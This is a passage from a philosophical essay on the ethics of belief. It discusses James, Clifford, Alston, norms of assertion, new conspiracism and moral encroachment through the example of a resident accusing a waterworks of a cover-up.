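3. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (T + F) > F.
4. So a person should believe when p > F/(T + F), and withhold when p is lower.

If someone thinks a false belief is nine times as bad as a true belief is good, then F = 9 and T = 1, so her threshold is 0.9. For her, believing a claim that is 80 per cent likely has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so she should withhold belief. Someone who weighs the two equally has a threshold of 0.5 and should believe the same claim.

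On this reconstruction, two people can agree about the evidence and still differ in belief. In the encyclopedia's example, the evidence makes a claim 65 per cent likely. One person has T = 1 and F = 2, so her threshold is about 67 per cent and she withholds belief. Another has T = 2 and F = 3, so his threshold is 60 per cent and he believes the claim. If both sets of weights are reasonable, so are both responses. In a public dispute, two such people would waste their time presenting each other with more evidence of the kind they already share. They would do better to say how likely each thinks the claim is, and then discuss how bad it would be to get it wrong.

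Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues against James that the weight on error (F) must be greater than the weight on truth (T). If T = 2 and F = 1, the threshold is one third, so a person should believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. She is sure to be right once and wrong once, for a total of +1, which beats the 0 she would score by withholding judgment. Yet believing both is absurd. If the same weights apply to a claim and its denial, believing both scores worse than believing neither only when F is greater than T, which puts the threshold above one half. James can still be bolder than Clifford on this model, but he cannot use it to justify believing things that are probably false.

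The model also fits poorly with the questions James cared about most, where the evidence gives no useful probability. Richard Pettigrew's *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) offers a second reconstruction that handles such cases better. It compares only the best and worst outcomes of each attitude and lets temperament decide how much weight each gets. Suppose exactly one of nine rival hypotheses is true, and a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good. Someone who gives the best outcome more than three quarters of the weight should believe one hypothesis and disbelieve the rest. Someone who divides the weight evenly should disbelieve eight and withhold judgment on the ninth. What to believe thus depends on optimism, rather than on probability as in the simpler formula. Because this rule ignores probabilities, using it where there is evidence would be reckless, which is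 a good reason for James's restriction to questions that the intellect cannot settle.

### Which costs may count

Magnus reads James's argument about truth and error as an early version of what philosophers of science call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never guarantees a conclusion that goes beyond it. Drawing such a conclusion risks error, but holding back risks missing a truth, so deciding when the evidence is good enough requires judging which mistake would be worse.

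Magnus allows a person to consider what she would gain or lose by believing a claim, both if it is true and if it is false, but not how pleasant it would be for the claim to be true. A voter who hopes that the governor is corrupt, because a scandal would help the other party, can't treat that hope as a reason to believe it. She may consider the damage a corrupt governor could do if undetected, which favours requiring less evidence, and the injury to an innocent governor, which favours requiring more.

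Axtell, in *An inductive risk account of the ethics of belief* (2019), describes the dispute between Clifford and James in terms of risk. Clifford considers risky believing irresponsible because it may harm others, while James lets each person choose their own risks, at least where an option is genuine.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

In a separate argument, James considers cases in which a belief affects the facts. A few highwaymen can rob a train full of brave passengers because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger fears that nobody will back him up. If every passenger believed that the others would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would even attempt to rob trains. James says that every social organism, such as a government, an army, a commercial system or an athletic team, exists because each member does his duty trusting that the others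 will do theirs. If people waited for proof that others were reliable before cooperating, they would never get it, because the proof comes from cooperating.

Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse, whose views Magnus and Jackman both dispute, reply that these cases are no exception to evidentialism, because if a person knows that her confidence will bring about success, her confidence is evidence of success. Magnus answers with another of James's examples, a climber who must leap across a gap and will survive only if he is confident. Suppose the climber's chance of survival equals his degree of confidence. Certainty that he will live and certainty that he will die would each prove accurate, so before he makes up his mind the evidence favours neither. Now add a 10 per cent chance that a gust of wind will ruin even a confident leap, so that his chance of survival is 0.9 times his confidence. The only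 degree of confidence that matches the chance it produces is zero. A climber who insisted on matching his belief to the facts would have to despair and fall, while a fully confident one would have a 90 per cent chance of living.

The reply succeeds for the climber, whose own nerve decides the outcome, but it is less convincing for the train. If it takes ten passengers to overpower the robbers, one passenger's private faith adds at most one person to the effort, and she may be shot if the other nine stay seated. A shared belief would save the passengers, but each has good reason to hold it only if the others give some evidence that they will act, such as a nod across the aisle. The example therefore supports giving public assurances at least as much as it supports believing without them.

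Beliefs that help make themselves true can also do harm. If each side in an election is convinced that the other will cheat, each may cheat first, and both convictions will come true. So a belief is not permissible just because holding it can make it true. Aikin and Talisse's summary of James's doctrine includes the condition that the outcome be morally preferable, and James needs something like it.

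Some readers think that James's whole defence rests on cases where believing a claim helps to make it true. Jackman disagrees, because the thesis in the lecture never requires belief to have this effect. A defence of religion that worked only if God's existence depended on our faith would give a believer little comfort.

### Which political beliefs qualify

Some political beliefs seem to meet James's conditions. He thinks we cannot wait for "sensible proof" before answering moral questions, because science can show what exists but not what is worth having. Whether a town should accept higher bills to protect a few vulnerable people is partly a moral question. The town can use measurements to find out who is at risk and what protection costs, but not to decide how much the money matters compared with the risk.

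Confidence in a cause can also qualify, and the Princeton notes use the civil rights movement as an example. If such struggles succeed only when people have faith that they will, then James would permit that faith even though the evidence leaves the outcome open. But "we shall win if we believe it" is a factual claim about how campaigns succeed, and Magnus rightly insists that evidence has to settle whether a belief has such power. Campaigners may also need less faith than they think, because believing "we can win" is often enough to get people to protest, and that belief usually has better support than "we will win".

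Trust in fellow citizens is the clearest case of a belief that may run ahead of the evidence. A party that hands over power after losing an election relies on its opponents to do the same when they lose, and by going first it gives them a reason to do so.

Most disputed claims of fact do not meet James's conditions for believing ahead of the evidence, however urgent they feel. It may be hard to find out whether a tax cut created jobs or whether an official took a bribe, but evidence could in principle decide both questions. A deadline does not make them forced options either. An election on Tuesday forces people to vote or stay at home, but they can do either while withholding judgment on the bribe. Campaigners often make an option look forced by saying "either you believe her or you are on his side". That has the same form as "either love me or hate me", which James gives as an example of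 an avoidable choice.

James's permission applies only to living options, in which both hypotheses are live, so it also may not cover committed partisans. James observed that his own audience believed in democracy and progress "for no reasons worthy of the name", because of the prestige those opinions enjoyed. Such social pressure can make one hypothesis seem obvious and leave its rival dead. James similarly argued that Christianity was never a live hypothesis for Clifford, whose talk of insufficient evidence concealed a settled conviction that it was false.

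### Tolerance as a norm for discussion

James ends by advising believers and doubters not to issue "vetoes" to each other or "bandy words of abuse", since both take a risk and neither can be certain. They should respect one another's mental freedom, and he thinks that only this inner tolerance can bring about an "intellectual republic".

James's view competes with Clifford's as a norm for public debate. On Clifford's view, believing on too little evidence wrongs everyone, so an opponent who does it deserves reproach, and saying so may be a public service. James would have both sides treat an unproved conviction on a genuine option as a risk a reasonable person might take. They need not agree with the conviction or stop arguing about it.

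Aikin and Talisse think that James's doctrine leads to dogmatism. They argue that a person who must believe wholeheartedly for her belief to be effective will come to regard doubt as a moral failing, in herself and in others. Magnus replies that James was a fallibilist, someone who holds that any belief may need correcting, and that he wanted inquiry to continue after belief as well as before. The text supports Magnus, though a reader could easily accept the permission to believe ahead of the evidence and forget the fallibilism. James seems to have seen this danger. Axtell quotes a late essay, "Faith and the Right to Believe", in which James says that faith must remain practical and not dogmatic, and must go with toleration, "the search for the most probable" and a full awareness of responsibilities and risks.

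The norm of mutual respect is most useful between people who agree that the evidence cannot settle their question. In politics, people often disagree about whether it can. When one side thinks the facts are plain and the other thinks they are still in question, an appeal for mutual respect may sound to the first side like a request to ignore the facts.

### Other people's risks, and acting without believing

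James defends a right to believe "at our own risk" when his own stake is important enough, but political beliefs seldom put only the believer at risk. The Princeton notes describe a revolutionary leader who must believe in victory to have any chance of it, but whose followers will suffer terribly if the revolt fails. They add that James never really considers the cases that mattered most to Clifford, where other people's well-being depends on what someone believes. Axtell similarly objects that the phrase "chooser of their own risk" begs the question against Clifford, whose argument began from the effects of belief on others.

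This objection seems right, but James's permission still holds in some cases. The train passengers share a danger and would share the benefit of resisting, so they at least share the risk of trusting one another. Someone who believes an accusation and repeats it puts the accused person's reputation at risk and has little to lose herself. Nothing in James's lecture justifies imposing that risk on someone else.

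A second objection is that belief is unnecessary. Brown (1996), in *William James's Will to Believe Revisited*, attributes to Bertrand Russell and others the complaint that a person who goes beyond the evidence should say he is adopting a hypothesis or gambling, not believing. A passenger can stand up because she hopes others will follow, even if she doesn't believe they will. In ethics-of-belief terms, she accepts the claim for the purpose of action.

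James replies in a footnote that "belief is measured by action", so whoever forbids people to believe a religion also forbids them to act as they would if they believed it. He adds that if faith made no difference to conduct, it would be superfluous and there would be nothing to argue about.

The reply is too quick, because people can act on a claim for one purpose and refuse to act on it for another. Magnus shows how to tell the difference with the case of Barry Marshall, who suspected in the early 1980s that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers. Most doctors blamed excess acid, and experiments on piglets had failed to show that the bacterium had any effect. Marshall swallowed a vial of the bacterium, fell ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize. He may have been only gambling, since his research funding was running out and he had more to gain than his colleagues. But in deciding how to treat patients,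 he and his colleagues had the same things at stake, and he was already recommending antibiotics while they were not. This suggests that he believed the hypothesis rather than merely betting on it.

James is right that conduct reveals belief, but only when we consider conduct across many situations. Marshall may not have needed his belief to swallow the vial. A colleague who thought the hypothesis had one chance in five might have done the same if his career had depended on it. The climber has more need of belief, because hidden doubt would weaken the leap. Marshall's hospital colleagues sensibly tolerated his conviction but did not let him treat ulcer patients with antibiotics until he had published better evidence. Public debate could follow the same rule, leaving people free to hold a conviction without letting it decide what happens to others.

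### Why James would not excuse the accusation

James's thesis does not entitle the resident at the town meeting to believe the accusation against the waterworks ahead of the evidence. She might think it does, because the accusation is live for her, people's health is at stake, and she feels that she cannot wait. But the question can be decided on intellectual grounds, since laboratory tests can show whether the water is contaminated, and records and witnesses can show what the manager knew. Nor is the belief forced on her, because she can take precautions without it, and believing the accusation cannot help make it true.

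The threshold formula does not help her either. On the generous figures used earlier, the whole accusation is 36 per cent likely. To believe it she would need a threshold below that, for instance with T = 2 and F = 1, but the same threshold would also require her to believe that the accusation is false, which is 64 per cent likely. The claim that the water is contaminated, taken alone, is 60 per cent likely. A neighbour who weighs truth and error equally would believe it, and one who thinks error nine times as bad would withhold belief. James's own conditions are stricter than the formula here, since a test could settle the matter for both neighbours.

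James would encourage her to trust the other people in the hall. If each resident assumes that nobody else will press the manager for the results, nobody will, and the meeting will end without them. She can reasonably stand up first, believing that others will support her, and she can give the manager a chance to answer honestly before she treats him as a liar. If she is wrong about her neighbours, she will embarrass herself in front of them, but she is entitled to take that risk.

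## The view that duties cover inquiry and speech, not belief itself

Some philosophers hold that moral duties apply to what people do before they form a belief, such as looking for evidence and thinking it over, and to what they say afterwards, but not to the believing itself. They argue that someone who believes a thing on poor evidence can plead that she could not help it, while the same plea sounds odd from someone who has published an accusation. On this view, nobody may reproach the resident for what she privately believes about the waterworks.

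### Alston's argument from lack of control

The main argument for this position comes from the American philosopher William Alston, who published it in 1988. He was arguing against the idea that a justified belief is one that breaks no rule about what to believe. Alston thought such rules "would seem to presuppose that belief is under effective voluntary control", and he denied that people have that control. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2*, a Harvard seminar handout from 2011, reconstructs the argument in detail.

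1. People have duties about what to believe only if they have voluntary control over what they believe. This applies the principle that "ought" implies "can".
2. They lack basic control over belief, the kind they have over raising an arm. Alston asked his readers whether they could start believing, at that moment, that the United States is still a British colony, if someone offered them $500 million to do it.
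3. They lack the immediate control that they have over opening a door, where one quick action brings about the result. A person can look for more evidence, but she can seldom look for it in order to end up with a belief she has picked in advance.
4. They lack reliable long-range control, the kind they have over their weight. Someone can read only believers' books and keep only believers' company, and still fail to believe.
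5. So people do not have enough control over their beliefs to have duties about what to believe.

The word "enough" in the conclusion allows for exceptions. For example, Richard Feldman pointed out that you can control whether you believe your office lights are off by switching them off (as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism*, 2024). Alston thought such cases were too rare to support a general system of duties. He also thought that many people who say they have chosen to believe something have really chosen to act on it, which is acceptance rather than belief.

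Bernard Williams argued that believing at will is impossible in principle. If I could acquire beliefs at will, I could acquire them whether or not they were true, and I would know this. But I could hardly go on seeing a state as my belief about the world while knowing that I had produced it regardless of how the world is. Jonathan Bennett replied by imagining the Credamites, who can sometimes will themselves into a belief and who immediately forget having done so. The Credamites may refute Williams's claim about every possible believer, but they don't show that people who remember willing a belief could hold it.

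Alston's case is weakest where he infers that because nobody can believe an obvious falsehood, nobody can help believing an obvious truth. As the handout notes, a person who stops believing a claim need not start believing its opposite. This gap in the inference is important because people can obey Clifford's rule just by withholding judgment.

Withholding belief may well be easier to control than believing. In an example of Brian Weatherson's, a student called Mark sees an orange juice carton in the fridge and believes there is juice, although his housemates often put empty cartons back. He could have stopped to consider that before he made up his mind. Danny Frederick goes further, holding that people can get rid of any belief they are aware of by doubting it. That seems too strong, since someone might remind herself that a stranger could be lying and still believe him. Weatherson's example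 is more persuasive, but stopping to consider a possibility is already a small inquiry, so people who think that duties cover only inquiry can accept the example.

### Responsibility without choosing what to believe

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that people have indirect control over their beliefs. I cannot decide what to think about climate change, but I can decide whether to read a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one by the Heritage Foundation, or neither. I can also reflect on what I already know. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who has learned that the sea may rise 0.6 metres by 2100, and who learned years ago that much of the island nation of Tuvalu lies lower than that, but who has never connected the two facts. Rik Peels bases his account of responsible belief on this kind of influence. He argues that a person believes responsibly if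 she had control over the factors that shaped her belief and either broke no intellectual obligation in forming it or had an excuse. According to Syndicate's *Belief, Control, and Evidence*, Miriam McCormick similarly holds that people are responsible for the mechanisms that produce their beliefs, partly because they can notice and correct for unreliable sources.

Alston considered such a view and rejected it as an account of justification. On this view, a person is to blame for a belief when she has neglected a duty of inquiry and would not otherwise have held the belief. A conscientious man who reasons badly may do everything he can and still hold a poorly supported belief, for which he is not to blame. A lazy man may neglect his duties and then stumble on an excellent report that gives him good grounds for his belief. So blamelessness is not the same as having good grounds. This is a fair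 point about justification, but it does not count against the moral view. The people the resident accuses want to know whether she was careless, and they can use a theory of duties to inquire to find out.

Feldman rejects Alston's first step, though he concedes the facts about control. In *Modest deontologism in epistemology*, he considers a winter day in Rochester, New York, where it snows about half the time, and admits that he cannot get himself to believe that it is snowing by thinking about it. But some duties come with a role, and they apply even to people who cannot fulfil them. A teacher ought to explain things clearly, even one who is hopeless at it. Feldman thinks that believers, likewise, ought to follow their evidence because that is what doing the job well consists in. The comparison explains how "ought" can apply to belief, but it supports blame less well, because we might blame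 the hopeless teacher for taking the job, but people do not choose to be believers.

Pamela Hieronymi offers a better reply. She agrees that belief is involuntary, and thinks this follows from what belief is. To believe that the water is contaminated is to have answered the question of whether it is. A person can answer that question only for reasons she takes to bear on it, and a cash prize for believing does not bear on it. But Hieronymi thinks people are responsible for their beliefs because beliefs are answers to questions. If the manager asks the resident why she thinks the waterworks is hiding something, she can't reply that the belief just happened to her, as cramps happened to her neighbour. The belief is her answer, so he may ask her to defend it and criticise her if she can't.

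The handout raises a related difficulty for Alston's first step. If "ought" requires voluntary control, it seems that "has a reason to" should require it too. Nobody would then have a reason to believe anything, including Alston's conclusion. A more sensible reading of "can" would require only that a believer be able to respond to reasons. Peels objects to accounts that require nothing more, because we would not hold someone responsible for her beliefs if she responded to reasons but had no way to gather evidence or improve her habits of thought. That is a good argument for adding indirect influence to Hieronymi's account, and actual people can both respond to reasons and influence their beliefs indirectly.

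None of this shows that a badly supported belief wrongs anyone. Hieronymi explains why it makes sense to criticise a belief, but the criticism may be purely epistemic. Her account is therefore compatible with the purely epistemic evidentialism of Haack and Feldman. The resident's neighbours could then criticise her belief as bad in the way a map can be bad, and reserve their moral complaints for what she did and failed to do.

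### Whether ordinary people think belief is chosen

Alston relied on readers who tried to believe something at will and failed. Several psychologists and philosophers have since asked larger numbers of people about belief and choice. In *Choosing and Refusing* (2018), Turri, Rose and Buckwalter ran seven experiments with participants in the United States, recruited online. In one, 350 people read about a governor's chief of staff. The governor announces that anyone who stays in his administration must believe that a certain bill will pass, and the chief of staff thinks to herself that she wants to stay and so chooses to believe it. Other versions replaced belief with one of nine other states, such as knowledge, intention or excitement. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that she could choose to be in that state. Belief received the highest average rating, 5.58. When the researchers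 asked whether she now believed it because she had made that choice, agreement was not reliably above the neutral midpoint.

In a later experiment, 213 people read about Malcolm, who has planned a party in the park and checks the forecast. When the forecast gave a 5 per cent chance of rain and Malcolm "chose" to believe that it would rain, participants mostly agreed that he believed it (5.63 out of 7). When the forecast gave a 95 per cent chance and he "refused" to believe that it would rain, they mostly denied that he believed it (2.54). Refusal was less credible when Malcolm seemed to see the rain himself. In another experiment, with 128 people, those who read that he had only checked a weather report thought that his refusal had worked (2.48), while those who read that he saw what looked like drops hitting the window sill were undecided (3.94).

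The final experiment also tested whether participants said "believes" only because they had no better word. In it, a man called Eric hears a rousing speech and chooses to "accept" that "we can do the impossible". Participants could tick "accepts", "imagines" or several other verbs as well as "believes", and 41 of 61 still ticked "believes".

Turri, Rose and Buckwalter conclude that the ordinary concept of belief allows for choice, which would refute Williams. They add that voluntary belief probably occurs, because people's everyday judgments about one another's minds are too successful to be badly wrong about something so central.

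Other studies partly support this. In *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, Cusimano and Goodwin report four studies in which people credited others with at least moderate control over a wide range of mental states. Their 2019 article, *Lay beliefs about the controllability of everyday mental states*, went on to compare mental states with behaviours, and its supplemental information lists analyses of how judgments of control relate to judgments of responsibility and character. Cusimano has also found that people hold someone more responsible for an objectionable attitude when they think that person has more control over it.

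These results are good evidence about why people blame one another for beliefs, but they do not show that anyone can believe at will. Participants judged characters in stories and did not have to form a belief themselves. When a character says he refuses to believe it will rain, readers have strong evidence of what he thinks, whether or not his refusal caused him to think it. Participants gave a lukewarm answer to the question about Mrs Platters that came closest to testing for a cause, though the score was higher (4.97) in a second version about a belief in extraterrestrials.

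In *Are We Pre-Theoretically Committed to Doxastic Voluntarism?* (2022), Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt present their own experiments and conclude that talk of chosen beliefs is compatible with the standard view that belief is involuntary. Their participants tended to call a belief chosen even when the person had clearly acquired it indirectly. Alston accepts that people can influence their beliefs indirectly, so participants who use "chosen" this way do not disagree with him.

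The experiments also cannot refute Williams by showing that people find the stories intelligible. Readers can follow a story in which a man travels back in time and prevents his own birth, even though that story may be incoherent.

Cusimano and Goodwin found in 2020 that people think others have more control over their beliefs than they have over their own. People can feel how the evidence limits what they themselves can believe, but may overlook this limit in others. In PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (2020), Cusimano says he thinks the feeling of low control is probably nearer the truth, though psychologists have not settled the question. If he is right, each side in a public dispute will tend to suppose that its opponents could drop their beliefs if they wanted to, and will blame them too much for not doing so. That is a practical reason to blame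 people for how they inquire and speak, which they plainly control, rather than for what they believe.

### What speakers need before they make a claim

Lawrence Torcello develops an ethics of inquiry and public discourse from Clifford's essay, and his work shows how demanding such duties can be. His main example is climate change denial. He argues that every voter has duties of inquiry, because voters make decisions for one another, and that public officials do wrong when they contradict a scientific consensus on which policy depends. Torcello follows Clifford in holding people morally responsible for their beliefs, since each belief prepares the way for others and spreads to other people. But someone who accepts Alston's argument could still accept Torcello's conclusions about voters and officials, because they concern inquiry and speech. The rule about officials needs an exception for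 those who have serious contrary evidence and publish it, since otherwise an honest official could never help correct a mistaken consensus.

For ordinary speakers, the strictest general norm of assertion is Williamson's knowledge rule. It explains why "The bus has gone, but I don't know whether it has" sounds self-defeating. It also explains why it would be wrong to tell a friend flatly that her lottery ticket has lost before anyone has seen the draw, however long the odds. It parts from its weaker rivals, which ask only for truth or for reasonable belief, in cases like these:

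| Assertion | Knowledge rule | Truth rule | Reasonable-belief rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accusation that happens to be a lucky guess | Forbids it | Allows it | Forbids it |
| A false test result that the manager reads out after a laboratory mix-up nobody could have noticed | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| An accurate lesson on evolution by a teacher who is a creationist | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it |

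Jennifer Lackey's example is a teacher whose faith keeps her from believing in evolution. She knows that the scientific evidence supports it, and she thinks she should teach her pupils what the evidence supports. Because she does not believe what she teaches, she does not know it, so the knowledge rule forbids her lesson, even though the lesson seems beyond reproach. Defenders of the rule can say that she breaks it for a good reason and that the manager has a perfect excuse for breaking it. Still, the reasonable-belief rule gives the more natural verdict on both, and applying it means judging speakers by the evidence they had, as Clifford judged the shipowner. The teacher's case also shows that the norms for speech differ from the norms for belief, since she asserts properly even though, on an evidentialist view, she should not believe as she does.

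In public debate, the choice between the knowledge rule and the reasonable-belief rule often matters less than it seems, because a speaker who does not know that a claim is true can usually make a weaker claim that she does know is true. The resident, for example, can report only that her neighbour is ill.

These rules cover only the moment of speaking. Another tradition, which goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, holds that to assert something is to make yourself answerable if it turns out to be false. Its followers disagree about whether an assertion also commits the speaker to justify what she says. Robert Brandom thinks it does, while Katherine Hawley, who compared an assertion to a promise to speak truthfully, denied it.

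### Lies, bullshit and sincerity

A liar says what he believes to be false and tries to make others believe it, so he has to keep track of the truth. Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for what people say when they don't care whether it is true, as long as it serves their purpose. He wrote of the bullshitter, "His eye is not on the facts at all." Frankfurt thought that bullshit is common wherever people have to talk about things they know little about, and a public meeting is one such place. The resident is not a liar, and so far she is not a bullshitter. She would become a bullshitter if someone in the hall asked her how laboratories test for contamination and she improvised an answer to keep the crowd on her side.

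A norm of sincerity gives no grounds for criticizing a speaker who says what she really thinks, which is why Chrisman (2022) argues in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* that sincerity is not enough. A speaker with discursive integrity takes responsibility for what she says, so that others can rely on it. When people disagree, she is able and willing to give reasons for her claim or to modify it. A speaker can have either quality without the other. Someone who meets every challenge with "Well, it's just my opinion" may be entirely sincere without taking this responsibility, and Chrisman says he knows philosophers who will defend a claim endlessly while leaving him unsure whether they believe it.

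He gives three reasons for thinking that public debate needs more than sincerity. One comes from deliberative democrats, who hold that an outvoted minority has reason to go along with the majority only if the two sides have exchanged reasons and taken each other's seriously. A devil's advocate can contribute to that exchange without believing what he says, while a sincere person who refuses to explain her views stops it.

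Another reason is that people often do not know what they think. Many say that burning fossil fuels is causing dangerous climate change and yet live as if it were not. They may be somewhere between believing and not believing, in which case there is no fact about whether they speak sincerely. Michael Ridge tries to save the sincerity norm by asking people to assert only what they believe they believe, but Chrisman considers this too weak. A speaker in this in-between state can still set out the reasons on each side and change her position in response to objections.

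Chrisman's remaining reason concerns testimony. We can take most people's word for most things, and Wikipedia would be useless if we couldn't. But on a disputed question of policy or morality, nearly every speaker is contradicted by someone just as sincere. A listener who knows only what each of them sincerely believes has no way to choose between them, so she needs to hear their reasons.

The argument from testimony is the most convincing of these because it doesn't depend on a contested theory of democracy or of belief. It is strongest for questions of value. But the resident's accusation is a claim of fact, so the town may do better to trust a competent laboratory than to weigh arguments made at a meeting. Even so, people need to know who did the testing and when.

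Discursive integrity has limits of its own. Mark Lance describes a politician who justifies his claims skilfully and retracts them gracefully when he meets a good objection, but does not believe them and so never acts on them. Voters who want to know what he will do in office need him to be sincere too. Being willing to answer objections also cannot replace checking a claim before making it. The resident might accuse the manager and promise to withdraw the charge if he disproves it, but he would then have to do the checking that she skipped.

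Chrisman hopes that people will develop better habits if they openly discuss how they should debate. His model is r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions that they accept may be flawed. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the post, and users publicly acknowledge the replies that have shifted their view. He leaves the question of how well this would work elsewhere to empirical research.

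### Reposting, and doubt without a claim

Some speakers try to get the effect of an accusation without making one. Räikkä and Baďurová (2025), in *On the Ethics of the New Conspiracism*, study a kind of political talk that Russell Muirhead and Nancy Rosenblum described in 2019. Traditional conspiracy theorists argue their case with pages of detail about rifles or collapsing buildings. The new conspiracists make bare allegations because these are politically useful, and repeat them instead of arguing for them.

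Räikkä and Baďurová distinguish two forms. In one, people sow doubt. They say, for example, that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, but will defend only the weaker claim that he might have been. They often present themselves as just asking questions. Räikkä and Baďurová consider them culpably ignorant, because the suggestions are so implausible that anyone should notice. This judgment is too quick for people whose friends all repeat the same story, since it may not seem implausible to them. But they can still ask where the story came from, because by Clifford's rule for testimony, repetition alone adds no evidence.

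An honest questioner wants an answer, asks someone who might have one, and stops asking after getting a good answer. "When did you last test the water?" can meet all three conditions. "What is the waterworks hiding?" presupposes that it is hiding something, so the resident would need the same grounds for asking it as for making the accusation.

The other group, whom Räikkä and Baďurová call agitators, do not even claim that their allegations might be true. One such allegation is that Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 campaign because he was already dead. Agitators say such things to show which side they are on. Räikkä and Baďurová deny that this is lying, since the speakers are not trying to be believed. They also deny that it is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter wants to get away with what he says, so a correction embarrasses him, whereas an agitator will answer that she never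 said it was true.

Räikkä and Baďurová think her fault is that she asserts nothing when she ought to. They compare her to a member of a ten-person team who hears a colleague propose spending cuts. If she argued against the proposal, she would expose her own argument to criticism. Instead she rolls her eyes and says something absurd, which lets her attack the proposal without taking that risk. They call her a kind of free-rider. The same behaviour would be harmless at a student party after midnight, where everyone has agreed to talk nonsense, but citizens in a political debate haven't agreed to that.

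The comparison shows an unfairness that neither a rule against lying nor a demand for evidence would cover. But Räikkä and Baďurová overstate their conclusion when they write that people who blame others in public debates should make assertions "and nothing else". They also accept jokes and loose talk, and a cartoonist who draws a minister with his hand in the till blames him without asserting anything. A narrower rule would be enough: anyone who accuses identifiable people of a particular wrong must be willing to say plainly whether she means it, and then either defend the charge or withdraw it.

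They also hold, following Richard Moran, that the speaker decides whether her words count as an assertion, which gives her too much power. After the 2020 American election, people who had blamed Venezuelans for fraud were accused of lying. They replied that their story was too ridiculous for any sane person to believe, but some people did believe it. If listeners could reasonably have taken the words as a serious claim, the speaker should have to answer for them as one.

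Reposting raises the same problem, because it is often unclear what a person says by passing on someone else's words. Räikkä and Baďurová note that some people forward stories about dangerous vaccines without believing or even reading them, just to convey that vaccine safety matters. Others forward things without considering whether they are true, a habit examined in experiments on sharing false news. Whatever the sender intended, each recipient sees one more person who seems to vouch for the story. A sender who has no grounds for an accusation should therefore not pass it on with only the words "worrying if true". If she has a good reason to share it, she should say where it came from and that she has not checked it.

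### Whether Clifford can force belief back in

Clifford insisted that no one can judge the action without also judging the belief, but his own cases do not require this. The shipowner stifled his doubts and sent the ship to sea without an inspection, and both are things he did. The variant in which the ship is sound may even favour a theory of inquiry. A proper inspection would have found nothing wrong and left the owner with the same belief, so it is hard to say that his negligence produced it. But he was just as negligent in not inspecting the ship, which is enough to make him as guilty as in the original case. The same is true of the islanders who published accusations without hearing the other side.

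Clifford's point that conviction spoils inquiry is harder to answer. A person who is certain sees no need to check, so a duty to inquire may not move the people who need it most. One remedy is to make the duty apply whether or not a person has doubts. A surgical team counts the sponges after every operation, even when everyone is sure that none is missing. Similarly, a rule that you ask people for their account before accusing them applies however certain you are.

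Such a rule can get the resident to call, but it can't make her weigh what she hears fairly. Suppose she calls, takes careful notes, hears that an outside laboratory found the water clean, and concludes that the laboratory must be part of the deception. She has carried out the steps of the inquiry, and if she says nothing, she has broken no rule of speech. Her mistake was in how she weighed the answer, which she hardly chose. On Hieronymi's account, the manager can still tell her that her conclusion is unreasonable and ask her to reconsider. So Clifford is right that a complete criticism of her has to include her belief, but he has not shown that this part of the criticism must be moral.

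### What the resident owes the meeting

On this view, the resident does nothing morally wrong by suspecting a cover-up, or even by being convinced of one. Her belief is badly supported, and her neighbours may tell her so, but her moral fault is that she did not check. She owed that effort to the people she is about to accuse and to everyone who drinks the water. If she seriously thinks the water is unsafe, keeping an unchecked suspicion to herself may wrong her neighbours more than asking an awkward question at the meeting would wrong the manager.

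At the meeting she may still report the illness and demand the test results. But she must not say that the waterworks is hiding contamination, or imply it by reading out the stranger's post or remarking that a lot of people are worried. If she makes the accusation anyway, she has further duties, even if she is sincere. When the manager asks how she knows, she has to tell him that she is relying on a case of stomach cramps and a stranger's word. If he answers with sound test results, she should withdraw the accusation in front of the people who heard it.

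## The view that moral stakes raise the evidence a belief needs

Some philosophers think moral duties apply to belief as well as to inquiry and speech. One group holds that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, so a person could wrong her neighbours by thinking the worst of them, even if she had looked into the matter and kept quiet. Another holds that the more morally serious a mistake would be, the more evidence a belief needs to be justified, a view known as moral encroachment. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, defends both claims but treats them as separate, because a person can consistently accept either without the other.

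### The man at the Cosmos Club

The historian John Hope Franklin was the first black member of the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington. Almost all the other members were white and almost all the staff were black. A woman at the club took him for a member of staff. Her guess was a good one based on the numbers alone, but it was wrong, and Franklin had every reason to resent it.

Those who think that beliefs can wrong people say that the woman wronged Franklin by what she believed, and would have wronged him even if she had walked past in silence. According to Basu, such a wrong is done to a particular person, lies in holding the belief rather than in what the believer does next, and depends on what is believed about the person. In her example, from the television series *Grace and Frankie*, a mother tells an interviewer harsh things about her two daughters and later offers to apologise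 for saying them. One daughter replies that what hurts is that "you actually believed them". If the mother had been lying to save the family company, the daughters would have had a different complaint.

Basu's explanation is that people depend on one another for their self-respect, so they care how others think of them as well as how others treat them. Marušić and White (2018), in *How can beliefs wrong*, similarly hold that believing people inferior because of their race or sex insults them, even if the believer respects all their rights and they never find out about the belief.

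Moral encroachment is the view that a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher. If so, the make-up of the staff might justify a belief about something trivial, but it could not justify the woman's belief about Franklin, because treating one of the few black members as a servant is harmful. Basu traces the idea to the philosopher of science Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that we want much stronger confirmation that a drug with a lethal ingredient is safe than that a machine for stamping belt buckles works properly. This is the argument from inductive risk that Magnus found in James, applied to the risk of harming other people.

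Defenders of this view disagree about which moral facts affect the standard of evidence. In *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind*, Fritz defends a moderate version, on which the standard depends on the moral status of the believer's actions and options. He counts Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger among its defenders. Basu and Mark Schroeder defend what he calls the radical version, on which the badness of the belief itself can make it irrational.

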